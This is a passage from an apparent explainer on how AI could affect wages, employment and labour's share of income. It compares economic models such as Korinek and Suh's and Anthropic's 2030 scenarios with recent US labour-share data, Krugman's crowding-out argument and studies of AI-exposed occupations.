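In the second row, the wage doubles even though the technology replaces two thirds of the labour and the labour share falls. In the third, so many firms want the new equipment that capital becomes scarce, and the wage falls below its starting level. Simon thought this was the only way better technology could lower pay.

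The guarantee is weaker when there are several kinds of workers and goods. Caselli and Manning show that at least one group of workers must gain, but that group could be small. The average wage is certain to rise only if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data suggest that they have been getting cheaper. If workers can move freely between occupations, they all gain, because pay in all occupations then rises or falls together.

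The constant interest rate is the assumption AI seems most likely to break. Caselli and Manning see no particular reason why technology would make savers demand a higher return, but they compare economies that have stopped growing. In a fast-growing economy, people expect to be richer later, so they need a higher return to put off spending. The economist Ben Moll replied to Digitopoly that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo had overturned the result by making the supply of capital less than perfectly elastic. Manning accepts this possibility in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, his slides on the same research, and points out that workers would then be suffering from too little investment, not too much.

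The theorem also does not rule out falling pay once robots are identical to people, because labour is then no longer in fixed supply. Caselli and Manning say that wages and all prices would fall to zero in their model, and that such an economy of "total abundance" needs a different kind of analysis. They list two other exceptions. Technology could help firms raise their prices further above costs, or the gains could go to the owners of some other scarce input, such as a rare earth needed to make robots.

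### A zone without AI

Restrepo proves that pay has a floor even when machines can do everything. Suppose that before AI, 100 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole population together produced $5,000 an hour. If the AI economy offered them only $4,000 an hour, someone could hire them for slightly more and have them produce $5,000 by working exactly as they used to, in a zone without AI. Competition to hire them would push their combined pay up to at least $5,000 an hour.

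The proof requires people and compute to be the only scarce inputs. Suppose the zone also needs land. It produces $6,000 an hour, of which $1,000 used to go on rent. If data centres and solar farms bid the rent up to $4,000, only $2,000 remains for the workers:

| | Output of the zone | Rent | Left for 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other scarce input | $5,000 | – | $5,000 |
| Land at the old rent | $6,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
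| Land at the new rent | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |

Restrepo acknowledges this but adds that the combined income from work, land and other scarce inputs can't fall. In the table, it stays at $6,000. He writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", which is true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant doesn't own the land they live on. He also expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit any fall in pay.

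The floor applies to total pay, not to each occupation. A zone made up only of translators could not feed itself, so translators may lose while workers as a group gain. The floor is also lower than today's pay, because the proof compares the AI economy with one that has no computing power at all, and today's workers already earn more because of the computers they use. Pay could therefore fall a long way from its present level and still satisfy the theorem.

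### The cliff before full automation

Korinek and Suh show how large such a drop could be. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, an economy needs many different tasks, and machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. In one of their examples the economy has ten units of capital for each worker, and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.2. Their formula gives these results if the amount of capital stays the same:

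| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation is very good for workers, because the tasks left to them are the bottlenecks. But everyone displaced by machines crowds into those tasks. Once about 83% of tasks are automated, the crowding outweighs the gain in output, and the wage falls by about 85%. It reaches its lowest point while people are still needed for 9% of tasks. By then there are so many workers for those tasks that some of them do work machines can do, for what a machine would cost.

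The wage ends where it began, at 1.0, so this example is consistent with the no-AI zone. Workers are no worse off than they would be without automation, but they have lost nearly all they had gained from it. A rising wage is also no evidence that the sharp fall in pay is far away, since pay is still close to its peak when four fifths of the tasks have been automated.

More capital can postpone the fall or reverse it, because machines then become plentiful relative to people again. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI takes over a large group of tasks within a few years, but an unlimited number of harder tasks remain for people. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year as investment catches up. With the simulations' parameters, pay permanently stops growing only if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks every year, indefinitely. Jones and Tonetti estimate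 that the rate in American business since 1950 was 1.7% a year.

If machines can do every task, no amount of saving keeps wages from collapsing. In the two simulations where machines reach that point, one within 20 years and the other within 5, wages fall before automation is complete, and the economy then grows by 18% a year. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6% a year to 40%. This clearly violates the assumption of a constant interest rate, on which Caselli and Manning's result depends.

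The size of the fall in pay is much less certain. The same parameters imply a final wage almost two thirds below the starting one. Trammell objects that this final wage depends on which features of the economy the modeller holds fixed while machines become perfect substitutes for workers. He says Korinek and Suh's choice has no particular justification, and that Korinek confirmed this when they discussed it. Another choice could give a much higher wage.

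Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even if automation continues at its historical pace and there are always some tasks that only people can do. The fixed input lowers the return on new machines, so investors eventually stop adding them while automation continues. Other technical progress, which the model leaves out, could delay the decline. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything.

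### A falling share that raises pay

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, ask whether further automation would now raise or lower pay in rich countries. Automation lowers labour's share of income but raises output per worker. They prove that, under constant returns to scale and competition, the labour share at which pay is highest depends only on how much capital there is per worker. As long as the actual share is above that level, automation can reduce the share and still raise pay.

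They estimate that this holds in all twelve countries they study: the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine members of the European Union. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which by their estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

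The direction of the effect is plausible, but the numbers deserve caution. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, a ratio of dollars to hours, so its result depends on the units. In its simplest version, with an elasticity of exactly 1, a lower labour share raises pay only if the share multiplied by that logarithm is greater than 1. The American estimate implies roughly $180 of capital per hour, which makes the product about 3.2. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars makes it about −1, which reverses the prediction.

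Autor and Kausik also warn that their result assumes new technology caused the fall in labor's share of income. If firms are instead using market power to keep more of what they earn, a lower share means lower pay. Even if Autor and Kausik are right about today, their conclusion is compatible with the later collapse in pay in Korinek and Suh's model, where automation also raises pay until most tasks are automated.

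### Where the models part

The results conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different assumptions, mainly about whether anything besides labour is in fixed supply, whether capital becomes scarce, and whether people still do any tasks.

| Model | Do any tasks stay human? | Another fixed input? | Supply of capital | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | Yes, labour remains the fixed input | No | Unlimited at a constant return | The average rises if investment goods don't become dearer |
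| Autor and Kausik | Yes | No | Fixed at today's level per worker | The average rises until the labour share passes its best level |
| Korinek and Suh, slow automation | Yes, an endless tail | No | Saving keeps up with automation | Grows indefinitely |
| Korinek and Suh, with minerals | Yes, an endless tail | Yes | Saving eventually stops | Rises, then falls |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | No | No | Grows, at a much higher return | May rise at first, then collapses and stays flat |
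| Restrepo | Not necessarily | No | Compute is the only capital | The total never falls below its level before AI |
| Trammell, two uses of capital | Machines can do without people | No | Moves from workers' tools to machines | Falls unless workers' technology keeps up |
| Barnett, long term | No | Yes, land and energy | Grows along with AI workers | Falls once invention slows, perhaps below subsistence |

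## How far could the shift go by 2030?

Most of these models describe where pay and income end up, but few give dates. Korinek and colleagues' model covers 2026 to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. Its three scenarios are called modest, substantial and extreme, and its five authors don't assign probabilities to them. Charles Jones is one of the five, and the model treats tasks as poor substitutes for one another, as his weak-link model does. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

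### What goes into the model

AI affects only cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62% of American workers. The remaining occupations include building, cleaning, cooking, driving, factory work and personal care.

Each scenario is a set of assumptions about how far AI gets and how disruptive it is:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
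|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost each time they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Value of an hour's job search outside one's own group, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |

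The first row weights tasks by what employers pay for them. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all human work that AI takes part in, which is 4%, 12% or 30% in 2030. Korinek and colleagues put the mid-2026 figure at 1.4%, since AI then affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of them. They call the 14% conservative. It comes from late-2025 data on the use of Anthropic's Claude models and leaves out tasks for which people rarely used Claude.

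The 2030 values are assumptions, though some have a precedent. About half of the conversations on Claude's website look like automation, where the user hands over the whole job. The share is about three quarters for use by other companies' software. In the United States, new tasks appeared about as fast as existing ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, then at about half that rate until 2017. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks.

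### The middle scenario step by step

In the substantial scenario, labour starts with 60% of income, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of them, and each use lowers the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, which is the 36% in the table. The gain in productivity is roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. The exact solution is 0.029.

If investors would supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, as Caselli and Manning assume, workers would receive the whole gain. Because labour receives 60% of income, a gain of 0.032 would then raise pay by 0.054, or 5.5%.

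Investors won't build that much by 2030 unless they earn more from it. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what a unit of capital earns. Automation increases the demand for computers and other equipment, and by 2030 a unit of capital earns 4.6% more than it would without AI. Because capital receives 40% of income, these higher earnings account for 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018 of the 0.029. Workers get the remaining 0.011, which is divided by 0.6 to give a wage gain of about 1.9%. This is about a third of the gain they would get if capital were plentiful.

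### When the average wage would fall

Suppose a firm pays people $100 to review contracts and then switches to software. If the software costs $64, the economy saves $36, which can go to higher pay or profit. If it costs $95, the saving is only $5. In both cases the workers lose the whole $100, and the firm needs more capital.

The average wage falls if that extra demand raises the price of capital enough to outweigh the saving. This is most likely when firms automate a lot of work for small savings (which economists call "so-so automation"), few new tasks appear, and investors are slow to add capital.

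Korinek and colleagues test how much depends on the supply of capital by changing the 3% response:

| Growth in capital for a 1% rise in its earnings | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labour share, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41% |
| 3% | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% | 47% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49% |

Wages here are relative to an economy without AI. The substantial scenario shows 2.1% rather than 1.9% because the full model includes unemployment and wages that adjust slowly. Labour's share of income falls in every row, but whether wages rise or fall depends on a number that nobody has measured for an AI boom.

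The authors chose 3% because companies can build data centres in a year or two and raise the money worldwide. They acknowledge that this requires more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They also leave out that savers tend to demand a higher return when the economy grows fast, which they say could raise the return substantially. Both points suggest that the wage gains in the extreme scenario are too high.

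Pay can fall when values from the three scenarios are mixed. If AI does 12% of the work, as in the substantial scenario, but each use saves only 26%, 90% of use replaces workers, and no new tasks appear, the model's equations put the average wage about 2% below its level without AI.

### The three scenarios in 2030

| Compared with no AI, unless stated | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
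| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the latest year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
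| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points, nearly as much as it fell in the United States over the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario, an economy that would produce 100 in 2030 without AI produces 132 with it. Without AI, workers would get 60 and capital owners 40. With AI, workers still get about 60 and owners get almost 73, so practically all of the increase goes to owners. Among workers, total pay falls from about 37 to 26 for the cognitive group and rises from about 23 to 34 for everyone else.

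The labour share therefore falls in all three scenarios, but the only clear fall in pay is for cognitive workers in the extreme scenario, who earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026. The model does not cover who owns the capital. If ownership stayed as unequal as it is now, most of that 81% rise in capital income would go to people who are already rich.

### Where displaced office workers go

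Cognitive employment falls by 21.5% in the extreme scenario, and all other work is in the second group. Demand for that work rises in step with GDP and falls only slightly as its price rises, because cheap office work is a poor substitute for it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits allow more projects, which require more builders.

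In the model, people move from offices into manual and interpersonal work, which pays a third more than it would have without AI. This is nearly the opposite of the scenario in which people are left with badly paid odd jobs serving AI systems. Some of the work would serve AI systems, such as wiring data centres, but the model does not separate those jobs from others.

Much of the pay rise comes from a temporary shortage of workers. In the model, other occupations would have to employ 39% more people to absorb everyone who should move. By 2030 they employ only about 13% more, since an unemployed software engineer can't become an electrician immediately. If workers could move freely, both groups would earn the same wage, about 7% above its level without AI. As people retrained, the 34% premium for manual workers and the 11.5% loss for office workers would both move towards that 7% gain.

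Whether office workers mainly lose pay or jobs in the meantime depends on how fast their pay adjusts. If it fell immediately, they would earn 42% less than without AI, and their unemployment rate would be only 2.6%. If pay took about seven years to close half of the gap, those who kept their jobs would earn 2.8% more, but 24% of office workers would be unemployed.

The model also leaves out capable robots, which matters most for manual workers. Robots that could wire buildings and look after patients would compete for the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to take. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. The omission is defensible over so short a period because humanoid robots are still few and limited, but the model would be a poor guide to the 2030s.

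The division into two groups is also crude. Anthropic's page suggests that coders might become nurses and notes that AI can't bathe a patient. But the paper puts registered nurses and teachers in the cognitive group, and in the extreme scenario AI affects 80% of that group's tasks.

### What else the model leaves out

In every scenario, governments do nothing in response to AI, there are no recessions, financial crises or catastrophes caused by AI, and there is no political opposition to data centres.

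In the scenarios, companies can also always sell what they produce. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that millions of unemployed people would normally spend less, so others would lose their jobs too. The 12% unemployment in the extreme scenario therefore looks too low, unless investment in data centres made up for the lost spending.

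These estimates assume that everyone within a group earns the same wage, and that an accountant who becomes a roofer earns a roofer's full pay from the first day. But displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10–20% less, and those who change occupation lose the most. The averages also don't show differences within the cognitive group, where a few people might earn much more by directing AI systems while many others lose their jobs.

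The model's outlook for labour may be too gloomy because the model excludes further improvement in machines at work they already did before 2024. In Jones and Tonetti's account, such improvement helped keep labour's share of income stable in the past. Some of the economists who reviewed the Anthropic paper also doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### What Americans expect

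Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They fed each person's answers into the model instead of asking for forecasts of GDP or wages.

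The typical results are close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, a labour share of 57% and unemployment of 4.6%. These figures are based on responses from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by then, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on work that suits it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

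The answers also depend on the wording. Based on answers about the eight tasks, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group said 27%. With the lower figure, AI would affect about 17% of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario. People may overlook how much of their own job AI could do, or they may know about parts of the job that a list of tasks misses.

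### How plausible is the extreme scenario?

The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030, or about 2.4-fold a year. The substantial scenario requires about 1.8-fold a year. By Epoch AI's figures, computing power has lately grown faster than either rate, so it is not an obvious obstacle.

Adoption may be slower. According to Nolan, data from the payments company Ramp show that 56.1% of businesses paid for AI tools in August, up only 0.4 percentage points in a month. That share is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a business that already pays for AI can use ten times as much without changing it. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, also expects AI to improve very fast but spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

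Most economists expect much less growth even from very capable AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The table compares the economists' median forecasts with the average growth that the Anthropic scenarios imply for the same five years:

| | Average GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
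|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 2.3% |
| Economists' overall forecast | 2.5% |
| Economists' forecast if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% |
| Substantial scenario | 3.6% |
| Extreme scenario | 7.9% |

"Rapid" progress meant that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots able to help in any home or factory. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Even in that case, they expected less growth than in Anthropic's substantial scenario, which has no such robots. The people surveyed from AI companies and policy institutes gave a median growth forecast of 3.7% for the rapid case, so the gap isn't simply a disagreement between economists and the AI industry. All of these forecasts predate most of the progress of 2026, but that mainly affects the 14% estimate, because the growth forecasts for the rapid case already assume very capable AI. Those forecasts reflect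 doubts about how quickly businesses would use it.

Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject the idea of double-digit growth within the next decade. Nolan reports that Moll lists five conditions, all of which such growth would require. Automation would have to spread faster than ever before, people would have to keep spending on what AI makes cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the new output. The world would also have to avoid a major cyber incident that destroys trust and investment, and AI would have to improve itself through automated research.

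The model takes the first two conditions as inputs and assumes the third and fourth. The fifth is AI systems that improve themselves, which Anthropic's page says the extreme scenario would probably require. The model doesn't derive the results of this self-improvement but builds them into its assumptions about what AI can do. Its own account of research adds almost nothing, because the only effect it includes is that a larger economy pays for more research. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, a figure presented as a lower bound.

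Moll has also bet on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms he agreed in August with the philosopher William MacAskill and others. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per head grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it would break even on average if it had a one in five chance of winning. Growth at the extreme scenario's final pace would win MacAskill's side the bet four years early.

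The three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, so they all predict low unemployment that year, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

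## What wages, jobs and income shares show so far

Labour's share of American income is at a record low, but average pay is still rising. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The same release shows output per hour growing faster than pay in each recent year:

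| | Output per hour | Hourly pay and benefits, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +2.0% | +0.1% |
| 2024 | +3.2% | +2.2% |
| 2025 | +2.3% | +1.4% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | +2.1% | +1.0% |

### How the share is measured and when it fell

The bureau adds up wages, benefits and employers' contributions, then divides the total by the value of output. It can't observe how much of self-employed people's income is pay for work, so it assumes their work earns the same hourly pay as employees' work. It leaves out government, non-profit organisations and the housing that homeowners provide for themselves. The businesses it includes produce about 76% of GDP.

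A second official measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits as labour income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that these fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while profits took a record share. If this pattern holds for the rest of the year, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Neither official figure is directly comparable with the 60% from which Korinek and colleagues' model starts, because the level depends on how labour income is defined. Changes within one series are more informative than differences between them.

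Even those changes are uncertain by a few tenths of a point. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second-quarter share at 52.9%, and Federal Reserve official Michael Barr still quoted 52.8% in a November speech, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The bureau has since revised its data back to 2021 and now treats the third quarter's 53.0% as the record low, so its second-quarter figure must have risen.

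Most of the fall in workers' share of income came before modern AI. Phillips (2026) charts the bureau's series in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 to a range of mostly 54–57% since 2010. On those figures, 9 to 12 of the 13 points lost since 1960 disappeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001.

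In the eleven rich countries that Autor and Kausik studied alongside the United States, including Japan and the United Kingdom, labour's share of income rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. Firms there could buy much the same machines as American firms, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the fall in labour's share in the United States.

### Rival explanations

Economists disagree about how much of the long decline in labour's share of income reflects automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). The automation explanation fits Jones and Tonetti's account, in which labour loses income whenever machines take over tasks faster than improvements in machines lower the cost of the work they do. But AI has had little time to contribute.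 Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI.

Much of the latest drop in labour's share came from rising prices. In the bureau's August figures, which it has since revised, businesses' labour cost per unit of output rose by 1.4% over the year to the second quarter, while their selling prices rose by 4.7%. Labour's share is labour cost per unit divided by price, so it fell by about 3%, or more than one and a half percentage points. A firm that had paid 54 cents in labour on a $1 product would have paid about 55 cents on a product selling for $1.05, without replacing any workers.

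*The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Michael Gapen of the bank Morgan Stanley found the same pattern among companies outside finance. He estimates that their profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter because they raised prices while their costs barely moved. Their profit margins reached 15.2% of the value they added, close to the highest since the Second World War. Gapen doubts this can last. Market power could explain why customers paid the higher prices, but so could a temporary surge in demand.

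Workers have also been in a weak position to ask for higher pay. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management points out that fewer than 7% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that firms are hiring so little that people struggle to move to better-paid jobs. He says wage growth has slowed to its weakest pace since May 2021, even though unemployment is only 4.1%.

Housing matters more for the whole-economy measure. National accounts treat homeowners as if they paid themselves rent, and that rent counts as income from capital. When rents rise, employees' share of national income can fall even if nothing has changed at work. This effect can't explain the decline in the bureau's series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes.

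Accounting can also change labour's measured share of income. If a dentist turns her practice into a company and takes part of her earnings as profit, the statistics count that part as capital income, even though she does the same work as before. Replacing worn-out equipment can also lower labour's share, because both measures divide by income before depreciation. Suppose a firm pays its workers 60, spends 10 replacing machines and leaves its owners 30. If it switches to short-lived chips that cost 20 a year to replace, and its output rises by 10 to cover them, labour's share falls from 60% to about 55%, even though workers and owners receive the same amounts as before.

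### Krugman's argument about crowding out

AI can affect pay even in jobs it can't do, if it draws away money that would otherwise have been spent on equipping workers. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that data centres divert investment from housing, manufacturing and other sectors that employ far more people for the same money, which leaves demand for labour lower than it would otherwise have been. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment, though he thinks real wages could conceivably fall. He also thinks a lower labour share of income would add to the political power of the small class of very wealthy people who own much of the capital.

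AI spending affects other investment mainly through interest rates. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), Krugman explains that when unemployment is low, a surge in private borrowing pushes up rates just as a government deficit can. Higher rates deter AI companies less than builders because AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. If the interest rate goes from 5% to 7%, the annual cost of owning $100 of chips that lose $30 of value a year rises from $35 to $37, or about 6%. For a $100 building that loses $2 a year, the cost rises from $7 to $9, or about 29%.

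In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) uses figures from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh to estimate how spending on data centres affects jobs. A typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it opens. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest data centre companies to spend over $10 trillion by 2032. Krugman concludes that this spending will support roughly ten million fewer jobs than it would have elsewhere. He credits Ricardo with the underlying idea. In June, Krugman had been sceptical that AI would do workers much harm.

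Krugman's evidence is that business spending on software and information equipment has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, which he attributes mostly to large inflows of foreign money. He finds no sign of a similar surge in foreign money now.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs agree that crowding out is happening but found less of it than one might expect, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). In their analysis, the AI boom displaces construction and other technology spending and raises companies' borrowing costs, but some of the displaced technology spending would have employed few people anyway. Imports also soften the effect, because making a chip in Taiwan doesn't use American builders or materials, even though the chip still competes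 with American housing projects for finance. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, partly because companies import so much of the equipment, as reported in Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*.

Krugman's jobs comparison depends heavily on what the data centres displace. A factory might have employed thousands of people, but fixed assets also include houses, which employ nobody once they are finished. Displacing a housing estate would therefore eliminate few permanent jobs.

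The production function used earlier gives a rough upper limit for the effect on pay. The American labour force has roughly 157 million people and, at $700,000 each, $110 trillion of capital. If the whole $10 trillion came out of that, workers would have 9% less capital, and the average wage would be about 4% lower with an elasticity of 1, or 7.5% lower with an elasticity of 0.5. Over six years, that would reduce wage growth by between half a percentage point and a little over one point a year, enough to cancel most or all of a rise as small as the 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The true effect should be smaller, since some of the money would not otherwise have been invested in America, many of the chips will have worn out by 2032, and AI may make some workers more productive. Krugman's argument is therefore a plausible explanation for slow pay growth in the next few years,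 but not for the decline in labour's share, which began in 2001.

### Workers in exposed jobs

Most research on AI and jobs compares occupations that AI affects a lot with those it affects little. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published one such study in March 2026. They started from a government list of the tasks in about 800 occupations and counted a task as covered if a language model could in principle speed it up and people often used Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude did by itself got full weight, and those it assisted with got half. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%. The 30% of workers with no coverage included cooks and lifeguards.

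Massenkoff and McCrory then used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among workers with no exposure. The gap between the groups has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small rise among exposed workers could easily be due to chance. The method would probably detect a difference of about one percentage point, so a recession confined to office workers that doubled their unemployment from 3% to 6% should have been visible.

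McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, contrasts this with a May 2025 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. McCrory attributes the lack of a relative rise to Claude's uneven abilities, since there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

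Young people are the main exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in records from the payroll company ADP that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6–16%, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. In the household survey, Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people of that age started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. They found no such drop among workers over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to college.

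In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In their 2025 paper, they found no significant effect of the chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

A later American analysis did find an effect on pay. Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo matched data on Claude use to wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Lichtenberg reports that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points slower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with low exposure, while employment did not change significantly. The slowdown was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant for the highest-paid quarter. They found no effect on blue-collar pay.

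Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, fewer than three on average for each quarter of the pay scale, so a downturn in a couple of them for reasons unrelated to AI could explain much of the result. Still, research at IESE Business School on 138 million workers supports this result. At firms exposed to AI, starting pay fell most for junior staff, fell less for mid-level staff, and held steady or rose for senior staff.

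### Why the studies disagree

Many of these results are compatible because they measure different things. A firm that stops hiring graduates doesn't make its existing staff unemployed. The graduates may not appear as unemployed programmers either, since the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, and many of these graduates have never had one.

Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in exposed occupations, and their employment in those occupations falls by 10%. That removes 1% of all jobs in those occupations. If half of the people affected find other work or return to college, unemployment among workers in exposed occupations rises by at most half a percentage point. Massenkoff and McCrory's method would probably miss a rise that small.

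Pay can also adjust instead of employment. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, office workers keep their jobs if their pay falls quickly and lose them if it doesn't. Apollo's combination of slower raises and steady employment would fit the first case. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone, so they may have been too early to capture their effects.

The exposure scores are crude. In a survey of nearly 14,000 workers, economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that such scores explain only about half of the variation in who uses AI. Based on their scores, 61% of medical secretaries should have used it, but only 16.8% did, because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. A study that counts people who hardly use AI as exposed understates any effect on people who do use it.

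All of these comparisons would also miss harm that affects all workers. If Krugman is right that data centres lower the demand for labour throughout the economy, pay falls in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and the gap between them stays the same. Displaced office workers who compete for other jobs would narrow the gap by lowering pay in those jobs.

Even if correct, the Apollo result is too small to explain the national figures. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing about $28 billion a year in wage growth, which they consider conservative. That is less than 0.3% of American labour income, and about a tenth of the fall in labour's share over the year to the second quarter.

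### Who owns the shares that gain

Many of the workers most exposed to AI own shares. In research that Lichtenberg describes, Morgan Stanley found that median pay is $97,000 in highly exposed occupations and $46,000 in the least exposed. Nearly 70% of workers in exposed jobs have a bachelor's degree, and college-educated households hold 85% of directly owned shares and mutual funds.

| Households | Shares and funds | Yearly income from work | Shares ÷ income from work |
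|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% of earners | $49.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion | 6.0 |
| Bottom 40% of earners | $1.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 0.9 |

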